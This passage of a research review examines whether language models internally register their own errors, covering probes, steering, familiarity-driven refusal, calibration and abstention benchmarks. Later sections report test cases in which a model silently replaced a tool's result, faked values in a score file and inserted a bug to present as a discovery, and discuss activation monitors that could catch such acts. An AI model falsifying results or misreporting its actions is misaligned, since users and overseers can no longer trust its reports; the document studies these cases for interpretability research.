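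A model can also get a question wrong even when it has the right answer stored. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first picked questions that a model answered correctly every time, both when it took the most likely tokens and when it sampled, so that later errors could not be due to missing knowledge. They then asked the same questions with a different introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, practise for a test, and the model has to answer for Bob, the weaker student.

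Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above the threshold, so a system that trusts every confident answer would accept them. *HACK* (2025), a related study with more prompts, reports 9% to 43%.

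Training a model to follow instructions seems to make this worse. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the plain Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Size did not help either. Gemma-2-27B made its errors with as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more.

The same confident errors recur under different introductions more often than chance would predict, so they are not just noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, 27% of the errors that were confident under at least one of the two introductions were confident under both, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. It is harder to judge how common such errors are in ordinary use. The Alice-and-Bob text contains deliberate spelling mistakes and describes Bob as only needing to pass, so some of the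 model's confident errors may be accurate predictions of what a weak student would write. The child's request does not have this flaw, but it is only one prompt.

### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

If activations encoded falsehood as such, a probe fitted to one kind of question should also work on others. The prompt and summary probes described earlier mostly did not. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a linear probe on each of several datasets and offers a geometric explanation. The direction that separates right from wrong answers on one task tends to be at right angles to the direction for another, so a score along one gives no information about the score along the other. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every general detector it tested did no better than chance on unfamiliar data,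 though it leaves open that detectors for a narrower kind of hallucination might transfer.

Failures on negated sentences are more informative. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On statements containing "not", the same kind of probe had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it ranked nearly every true statement below nearly every false one. This is probably because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same association, and the early layers encode that association but not yet what the sentence claims about it. This would be the same confusion as in the Obama example. In the middle layers, the probe also worked on negated statements, so the activations there contain something closer to truth, at least for sentences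 that the model reads.

Results from a larger model are more encouraging. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of true and false statements, and a probe for any one type worked on the other four. These probes did not work on sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lie scored 0.28 on the five ordinary types, so it mostly ranked true and false statements backwards. A single probe trained on every domain did well on all of them. This model therefore has a common direction, but a probe may not find it without examples of every kind of error. Lies are also an easier case in one respect, since the right answer is available for comparison.

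Overlap between training and test questions may have raised the transfer scores of 0.88 to 0.99 from Hindi or English to mixed Hindi and English. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* made its mixed questions by replacing up to about 40% of the content words in the Hindi questions with English, so every mixed test question was a variant of one used to train the Hindi probe. This may be why probes trained on Hindi usually scored higher on the mixed questions than probes trained on mixed questions did.

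The entity detector of Obeso and colleagues is better evidence of transfer, because it worked on medical answers and mathematics problems without training on either. Mistakes in mathematics rarely come from a missing fact, so probes on finished answers must detect more than missing knowledge, probably including the model's own judgment of the text it has read.

### What the model's own activations add

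To find out whether a model has information about its errors that others lack, researchers have to compare it with an outsider, such as another model that receives the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For example, they trained one probe to predict from Llama's activations on the question whether Llama would answer correctly, and another to predict the same thing from Qwen's activations. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage over another model's.

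Ashuach and colleagues argue that this comparison hides the advantage of a model's own activations, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If Qwen's activations show that Qwen doesn't know an answer, Llama usually doesn't know it either. So they retested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own activations now did better in all nine comparisons on factual questions, by about 5%, but still had no advantage on mathematics. The gain on factual questions grew from the early and middle layers onwards, where models retrieve stored facts, which fits with the finding that activations mainly reflect retrieval. However, on these questions, a probe that uses Qwen's activations to predict whether Llama is right is misled by anything it has learned about Qwen's own knowledge. The test is therefore good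 evidence that a model's activations contain private information, but it doesn't measure how much less accurate predictions from another model's activations would be in ordinary use.

Once a model starts writing, an outside observer can also use its words to predict whether its answer will be correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied 412 responses from a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. None of the responses had stated an answer after 48 tokens. Activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, while a simple classifier based on the words so far reached 0.641. But the study reports that a fine-tuned language model made better predictions from the same words than the simple classifier did, and that the activations did not beat every such text-based predictor. Only 45 of the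 412 answers were wrong, so the estimates are rough.

When the answer is finished, the activations are compared with an even stronger baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built this baseline from nearly everything except the activations: the prompt, the answer, token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and, on one task, the model's stated confidence. They trained a separate predictor on each kind of information and another to combine the scores, then added a score from the activations. One task was to recall identifiers from catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, where an identifier missing from the catalogue counted as invented. The other was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

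*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) used an external detector to score every word of answers based on documents. The detector used 33 numbers per word, including whether the word appears in the source, how well the sentence follows from the source, and how surprising the word is to a small separate model. A network that reads the whole answer in both directions turned these numbers into a score, so the detector works only after the answer is finished. The table gives the AUROC in both studies.

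| Study and model | Task | Outside information | Own activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Invented identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Invented identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
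| Itkin, LLaMA-2-7B | Words in document-based answers | 0.770 | 0.637 | 0.748 |
| Itkin, Mistral-7B | Words in document-based answers | 0.833 | 0.631 | 0.793 |

For Llama, adding the activations raised the AUROC by 0.004 on identifiers and 0.039 on multiple choice. There was little room for improvement on identifiers, where the AUROC was already close to 1.0. As a share of the remaining distance to 1.0, the improvement was about 14% on identifiers and 16% to 17% on multiple choice, for both models. The identifier test also favours detectors that use only outside information, because the same identifiers could occur in both training and test data. Such a detector could learn which identifiers were invented, and for Qwen the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. This would not work for a newly invented identifier, and Li and colleagues say that their data do not support an estimate for unseen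 ones. On multiple choice, a single probe did slightly better than all the outside information combined, part of which required asking the model repeatedly. A probe can therefore be worth using because it takes little compute, even where it adds little information.

Itkin concludes more strongly that the model "does not 'know' it is hallucinating". His linear probes scored only 0.54 and 0.57, and the best of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers, each tested separately, reached 0.59. But adding activations to his 33 features made the detector worse, which extra information should not do to a well-fitted detector. With 16,384 activation values per word, the network may have learned accidents of the training data. His labels also cover every word of an unsupported stretch, typically about five tokens. He cites work by Snel and Oh, who found on the same benchmark that token probabilities often reveal the start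 of such a stretch but almost nothing about the rest. In "Kendal, Westmorland", for example, the county follows naturally from the town. Obeso and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring a high score on only one token of a name. Itkin's result is good evidence that these two models' activations do not contain an easily readable signal at every unsupported word, but it does not rule out a signal where the invention begins. He also notes that probes on whole responses have reached about 0.87.

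*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used activations from a separate model, the observer, instead of the model that wrote the answer. The observer read the source, the question and the finished answer, and a linear probe took as input the average of the observer's middle-layer activations over the answer. The probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses and reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 with four different observers, the smallest of which had 3 billion parameters. The responses came from six models, including GPT-4, whose activations are not public. Removing any one of the six from the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

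Their experiments also support the suspicion about Itkin's probes, which used answers from the same collection. A probe given all 5,120 numbers from the largest observer fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.801 on new answers. Compressing those numbers to 512 raised the score on new answers to 0.894.

The observers' activations revealed more about unsupported answers than their replies did. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer whether any part of the answer lacked support, the AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728. They used only one prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap. Their probe's score is also somewhat inflated, because the six writers hallucinate at very different rates, and identifying a writer that hallucinates often is easier than identifying a bad answer. When each writer's answers were scored separately, the probe's average AUROC was 0.857.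 On another benchmark, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries.

A high score from an observer does not prove that the writer's activations marked the error during writing. However, Rathmayr and colleagues did not test the writer's own activations in the same way, so we cannot tell from their study whether those would have added anything. Their task also suits an observer unusually well, because the observer can see everything needed to check the answer. For the invented birthplace of Orla Tenniswood, an observer would have no source to compare and would have to rely on its own knowledge or a general suspicion of obscure names. Ashuach and colleagues also found private information on factual questions that models answer from memory. Most of these comparisons used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ashuach and colleagues found the same pattern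 in a model with 32 billion, although the larger model was also a better observer.

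## Does the model itself act on the signal?

Models act on at least one such signal, namely whether they recognise a name. In models that sometimes decline to answer, recognising the name makes a refusal less likely, and researchers can switch refusals on or off by changing the activations involved. Models still fabricate in many cases despite this signal. Some encode that a name is unfamiliar but answer anyway, and others recognise the name but don't have the fact.

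### How to test whether a model uses a signal

A probe only measures a model's activations. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

One method is steering. Researchers choose a direction **d**, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation **x**, and add a multiple of it while the model is running:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

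If adding a direction for unfamiliar names to a question about Einstein makes the model decline to answer, the direction can control refusal. Another method, ablation, removes the direction. Researchers can do this permanently by editing the model's weight matrices W so that no part of the model can write along **d** (here a row of numbers with length 1):

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W\,\mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{d}$$

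If the model then stops refusing, it was probably relying on that direction.

Both methods can mislead. A large α pushes the activation to values that no ordinary text produces, and the model may then respond through mechanisms it doesn't normally use. Ablation can miss a signal the model uses, because removing one copy changes little if the same information is available elsewhere.

### Features for known and unknown names

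In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues applied both methods to Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model to complete facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

They then used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, and recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for unknown names is

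$$s = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where each f is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They wanted features that work for every kind of name, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score among the four types. They also dropped any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens.

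The best features for known and unknown names were in the middle layers. The feature for known names was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the feature for unknown names was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the feature for unknown names was active on 53% of the titles and the feature for known names on 6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. The feature for unknown names was therefore inactive on nearly half of the songs in the small Gemma, although a few of the titles may have been in the training data.

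Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which has had only pretraining, but tested refusals in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the direction for unknown names made the small Gemma refuse almost every question of every type. It also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the direction for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. Since the features come from the base model, later training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

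The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama, and adding Llama's direction for known names did not reduce its refusals. The effects also depend on how strong the steering is. The table shows the small Gemma's replies when asked for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it has no information about.

| Steering strength α | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | He was born in Berlin |
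| 100 | He was born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | It has no access to such personal details |
| 400 | It can't find a player of that name |
| 500 | He is a professional soccer player |
| 700 | It asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 1,100 | Garbled text about baseball |

The main experiments used strengths from 400 to 550, about twice the size of the activation. At 500, the model was already making a new unsupported claim.

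The features also affect recall. Some of the model's attention operations copy facts about a person from the name to the end of the prompt. Adding the direction for unknown names made these operations attend less to the name, even when the name was a known one. Adding the direction for known names had the opposite effect. This fits with what Cheang and colleagues found, that low attention to the name is a good sign that an answer isn't based on knowledge. The results for the larger Gemma were again less clear. Its best feature for unknown names reduced attention significantly more than a random feature did in only one of ten comparisons, although its second-best did so in nine.

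The signal may still be too weak to stop the model from giving a wrong answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, had answered. One feature, read before the answer began, still separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature is active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is under investigation. The model therefore answered despite having some information that it might be wrong.

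### How recognising a name switches off a refusal

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer such questions. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to other features and to the next word. They described the following steps:

1. The prompt has the form of a conversation between a user and an assistant. This form alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model starts out inclined to decline. Without the conversational form, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".
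2. The user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. Features for unfamiliar names become active and strengthen the "can't answer" features. Other features favour naming a sport, but they are too weak, and the reply begins with an apology.
3. The user asks about Michael Jordan instead. Features specific to Jordan activate features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model replies "Basketball".
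4. The user asks for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The features for known people and answers become active, though less than they did for Jordan, and suppress the refusal. But the model has no reliable answer, so it names a famous paper from Karpathy's field that he did not write.

When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined.

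The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features in the question about Karpathy, the model refused. However, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The changes that worked generally had to be large compared with the features' original values. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

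The misfire shows a weakness in using familiarity to decide whether to answer. A model that recognises a person probably knows something about them, but may not know the fact in question. A model with this mechanism could decline a question about Orla Tenniswood and still invent a birthplace for a famous botanist whose books it knows well. The Karpathy answer also resembles the associated errors that probes detect poorly, because a real link between the researcher and his field led to the wrong title.

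### Newer models and a stricter test

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve chat models from four families on Polish names. In every family, a probe at the last token of the question separated real names from invented ones. But only one model, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer without special prompting or steering. In that model, steering along a single familiarity direction at one layer raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered refusals on unknown names from 73% to 0%.

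The link to refusal also appeared without steering. Gemma-4-12B refused to answer about 7 of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those its activations marked as less familiar. Among obscure and invented athletes, familiarity was a weak predictor of refusal, so other information must affect the decision too.

Qwen3-14B also encoded the difference between real and invented names, but it kept answering. Its answers were rarely correct, and even for the most-viewed tenth of the real names it was right only 16% of the time. Brzezinka had switched off the model's written reasoning, and leaving it on might have made the model more cautious. Still, these results are good evidence that a model can have the signal without using it to refuse, and that whether it refuses probably depends on how its developers trained it to respond to unfamiliar names.

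A direction that detects invented names may favour fabrication. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated questions about fake things from questions about real ones. On questions about fake things, this direction lowered the scores of words that would begin a refusal. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was about to repeat the name, giving "Nor" a probability of about 99% at the layer studied. The part of the activation unrelated to detection was typically about twelve times as large as the detection signal. The analysis covered only the direction's direct effect on the output, so later layers could still have used the information differently.

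Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, returned to the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had steered in the small Gemma. They reproduced the strong effect of steering with the feature for unknown names, but asked whether the feature has that effect at the values it takes on real questions. To test this, they matched each question about an unknown name with one about a known name. They then copied the feature's value from the first question into the second and measured how much of the normal difference in abstention this produced:

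$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(\text{known},\, z_{\text{unknown}}) - Y(\text{known},\, z_{\text{known}})\,\right]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

Here Y is whether the model abstains, z is the feature's value, and Δ is the normal difference in abstention between the two kinds of question. Suppose the model abstains on 10% of the known names and 60% of the unknown ones. If copying the value raises abstention on the known names to 15%, the result is 5/50, or 0.1. A result of 1 would mean the feature's natural value is enough to reproduce the whole difference.

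When Che and Li copied the feature's natural values, they produced only a small fraction of the difference. Abstention rose clearly only when they pushed the feature beyond its natural range. The test can detect effects of this size, since it did so for a separate direction that controls refusals in general.

Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between activations for known and unknown names. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying its value into questions about known names had a strong effect, but removing it from questions about unknown names did little. Llama probably has the same information in several places, so one copy is enough to cause an abstention and losing one does not prevent it. Gemma showed the reverse, which would make sense if abstention there requires several signals together. They also cite a replication by Vicentino on a Qwen model, in which steering a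 single feature did not improve calibration but ablating several features increased hallucination.

The evidence from these models suggests that recognition influences refusal, but that the two published features account for only a small part of that influence. Most of it is probably spread across other features. Brzezinka's steering shows that a direction can control refusals in a newer model, but not how much the model's ordinary refusals depend on that direction.

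### An unreported tool result

A model can also fabricate an account of what it has just done. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it with a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The user asked the model to compute the answer with a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, giving the user the false impression that the tool had produced that number. The instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user, but they also required the model to report results accurately.

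Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined this case with a method that turns activations into text. It uses two modified copies of the model. One copy receives an activation **h** and writes a short description z of it. The other, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original, by minimising

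$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2$$

A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that result instead of the tool's output. They mentioned deception and an incorrect report only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. If so, the signal came too late to affect the choice of number. The model could still have added a sentence about the tool's result, but it did not.

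The researchers checked the account with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. Its answer drew on the tool's output, but more strongly on the earlier result. This confirms where the 491 came from, but not that the model registered a deception. The descriptions are the only evidence of that in this check.

Those descriptions can be fabrications too. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation but does not directly require each statement to be true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a specific source that the text did not mention. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred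 at several tokens rather than appearing once.

By these standards, the evidence that Opus registered a deception is mixed. Deception is a general theme, which strengthens the evidence, but it appeared only at the answer token. If the activation contained both numbers, the copy that writes the descriptions may have inferred the deception from them.

### An edited score file

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced a different way to read activations, the Jacobian lens. For every word in the vocabulary, it finds a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. Researchers first measure how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t affects the last layer's activation at that token and all later ones. They average the effects over a thousand prompts:

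$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

They then multiply an activation by this matrix and convert the result into word scores, as the model does at its last layer. The lens outputs a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce. Unlike the descriptions, this list can't contain a made-up story because it has no sentences, but researchers still have to interpret a few isolated words.

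In another test, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score. The model wrote that it would edit the file containing the score, and then did so without improving the system. "Realistic" ranked high in the lens on several words of the sentence in which the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" ranked high as the model typed the false values. The paper suggests that "realistic" reflects an intention to make the false data look plausible. This signal appeared before the false values, but it did not stop the edit and may even have been part of the plan.

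In a similar case, the model searched a program for a bug, failed to find one, and decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed course. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word that suggested deception.

The lens results also complicate the conclusion about the unreported tool result. In a test where Opus silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value, "hiding" appeared before the output arrived, which the paper attributes to instructions that described tool calls as private. "Secret" appeared immediately after the wrong output. These words may reflect the instructions rather than a plan to mislead, but they were readable before the model answered in this test, so we can't safely conclude that such a signal arises only at the misreported number.

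Patterns that the lens reads can influence behaviour. When researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the lens although the word was not in the question. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. There is no comparable experiment for the score file, so those readings do not show that the pattern for "manipulation" helped cause the edit.

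### Why unwitting fabrications may leave no such mark

The lens can probably detect deliberate falsification because it takes more than one step. To fake a score convincingly, a model has to represent the real situation, the false result it wants, and how to make that result believable. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude relies on the patterns read by the lens for multi-step reasoning. When researchers removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text, performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, but the model still wrote fluently and could find facts in a passage about as well as before. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts does not involve these patterns either.

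A model can invent a birthplace such as "Kendal" using only its ordinary process for naming a plausible town after "was born in". Unlike deception, this doesn't require the model to suppress a true birthplace, which it lacks, or to represent its answer as false. A probe may still detect a signal that the person's name is unfamiliar, but that is different from a signal of deception.

This explanation is an inference, because the cases above include no unwitting fabrication for comparison. Anthropic also selected them as examples where the lens revealed something, so they don't show how often a model falsifies deliberately without the lens revealing it. According to the paper, a model could also come to perform a well-practised misbehaviour automatically, without using these patterns. If the inference is right, a monitor that searches activations for words such as "fake" or "manipulation" could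 catch the edited score file but would miss most invented birthplaces.

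## How well can a model say that it does not know?

Models can often indicate which of their answers are unreliable, but how well they do this depends heavily on how they are asked. Current models also differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. On one hard test of factual knowledge in autumn 2026, two of the three highest-scoring models answered about 5% and 22% of the questions incorrectly.

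### Four ways of asking

Researchers have four common ways to find out whether a model knows a fact, such as where Orla Tenniswood was born. They can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. Before it writes an answer, they can obtain a probability that it knows the answer. After it has written one, they can show it the answer again and measure the probability it gives to "true". They can also leave it free to write "I don't know".

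Research on this subject largely starts from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them only pretrained. They put a question and the model's own answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability of "(A)" as the next token, which they call P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and therefore not very informative. Examples helped, mainly by bringing P(True) closer to how often the answers were correct. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped further on short answers, but less on programs and mathematics problems. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than their own.

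Kadavath and colleagues added an output to a model for the probability of "I know", or P(IK), and trained the whole model to use it. The model wrote 30 answers to each trivia question, and the target was the fraction that were correct, so 20 correct answers gave a target of 0.67. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 0.93 for simple arithmetic, 0.69 for writing short programs and 0.62 for mathematical word problems. Training on three more kinds of task raised the score on word problems to 0.75, although none of the three included such problems.

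P(IK) is closer to a probe than to a report, because the model never puts the number into words. Kadavath and colleagues also tried asking the model "With what confidence could you answer this question?", with answers from 0% to 100%. They saw no major gains from this in early experiments and continued with the extra output that produces P(IK). Their P(IK) results are therefore weak evidence about what a model can tell a user.

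### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers to which it gives 80% are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% to half of its answers, of which 40 are right, and 30% to the other half, of which 10 are right. It was too confident by 10 percentage points in the first group, where 80% were right, and by 10 in the second, where 20% were. The expected calibration error is the average gap over N equally large groups:

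$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - x_i|$$

If x is the average probability in a group and y is the share of right answers, the error is 0.10. A second model that gives 50% to every answer and gets half of them right has an error of 0, but its probabilities are useless for deciding which answers to trust. Its AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.80 for the first model (counting ties as half).

Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration. The model was biased against choosing that option, even after seeing examples. In a multiple-choice test, choosing "none of the above" is the closest a model can come to declining to answer, so this bias was an early sign of a problem that later benchmarks confirmed.

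Further training on human ratings made the model's probabilities look much worse. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired them by dividing the model's scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options, for example, 99% becomes 86%. The same correction worked on three tests and added no information about any question, so the training probably distorted the scale of the numbers more than the knowledge behind them.

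### Asking about invented references

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked six models for five existing titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if Bing found no match. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles, ChatGPT 60% and the largest Llama 2 model 66%.

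They then tested two ways of catching the inventions:

1. The direct method asks the model ten times whether the reference exists. The score is the share of "yes" answers.
2. The indirect method asks for the authors in three separate sessions, so the model can't copy its earlier answer. The same model then estimates how much the lists of authors overlap. If two lists are identical and the third has nobody in common with them, the overlaps are 100%, 0% and 0%, and the score is 33%.

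For GPT-4, the two methods did about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.89 for the simplest direct question and 0.88 for the indirect one. The indirect method was better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model, but no method worked well on the smaller Llama models.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in this sense be said to "know" when it is inventing a reference. The indirect method supports this only weakly, because it detects inventions by comparing sessions, and no single session has to contain a judgement. GPT-4's direct answers are better support because they are the model's own judgements of the title. However, GPT-4 gave them only after the title existed, which was too late to prevent the fabrication.

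Consistency can also mislead. In all three sessions, GPT-4 attributed an invented title, *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The repeated answer came from a real association, as in the example of Obama and Chicago. Conversely, the method can reject a real paper because the model has stored its title but not its authors.

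More recent tests show that a reference can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a 2026 test with 950 opening questions and two follow-ups to each. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a reference error rate of 38.6% without web search and 7% with it. The rate of claims that the cited source did not support was 83.9% without web search and 29.5% with it. Asking whether the paper exists would therefore miss most of the fabrications from a model with web search.

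### When models should decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out something essential, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of a drug given at 5 mg per kilogram. The main measure was recall, the share of such questions on which a model declined to answer, asked for clarification or at least expressed uncertainty.

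Kirichenko and colleagues measured whether models declined to answer. Recall ranged from nearly zero on a set of medical questions to nearly perfect on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows. Llama models with 405 billion parameters did hardly better than those with 8 billion. Kadavath and colleagues had found that self-evaluation improves with size, but they measured the model's probabilities, not whether it declined. A larger model may therefore have better information about its errors without declining more often.

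Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, with the models they were trained from. The additional training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail, and some gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their written steps. A small Llama model graded the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. All the tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

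*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but fail to explicitly decline the unsolvable ones. Similarly, on ordinary questions, the prompt probes described earlier mostly did much better than asking the same models in advance whether they could answer. A model's statements are therefore often a poor guide to the information it has, although better wording might narrow the gap.

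### Current rates of wrong answers and abstentions

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured abstention on 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools and were under instructions to answer only if confident. The test, which the company Artificial Analysis runs, counts correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and declined (a) questions, and combines them as follows:

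$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a correct answer raises it. The threshold formula of Kalai and colleagues therefore implies that answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested in November 2025.

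The first three rows of the table come from that test. The fourth uses the April 2026 standings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and the last two use *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from autumn 2026. Each source gives two figures for each model, and the rest are calculated from the formulas, so they are approximate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
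|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

The best index on the original questions rose from 5 in November 2025 to 44 in early September 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first. Much of this gain came from greater knowledge, as the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 67%. Knowledge alone can raise the index substantially, as it did for GPT-5.5, which answered many more questions correctly than GPT-5 but was slightly more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacked the full one. The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others because version 1.1 dropped questions that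 had become too easy.

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon took the same version of the test. Fable got about nine percentage points more of the questions right, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. When Fable lacked the full answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three, compared with one in nine for Gemini.

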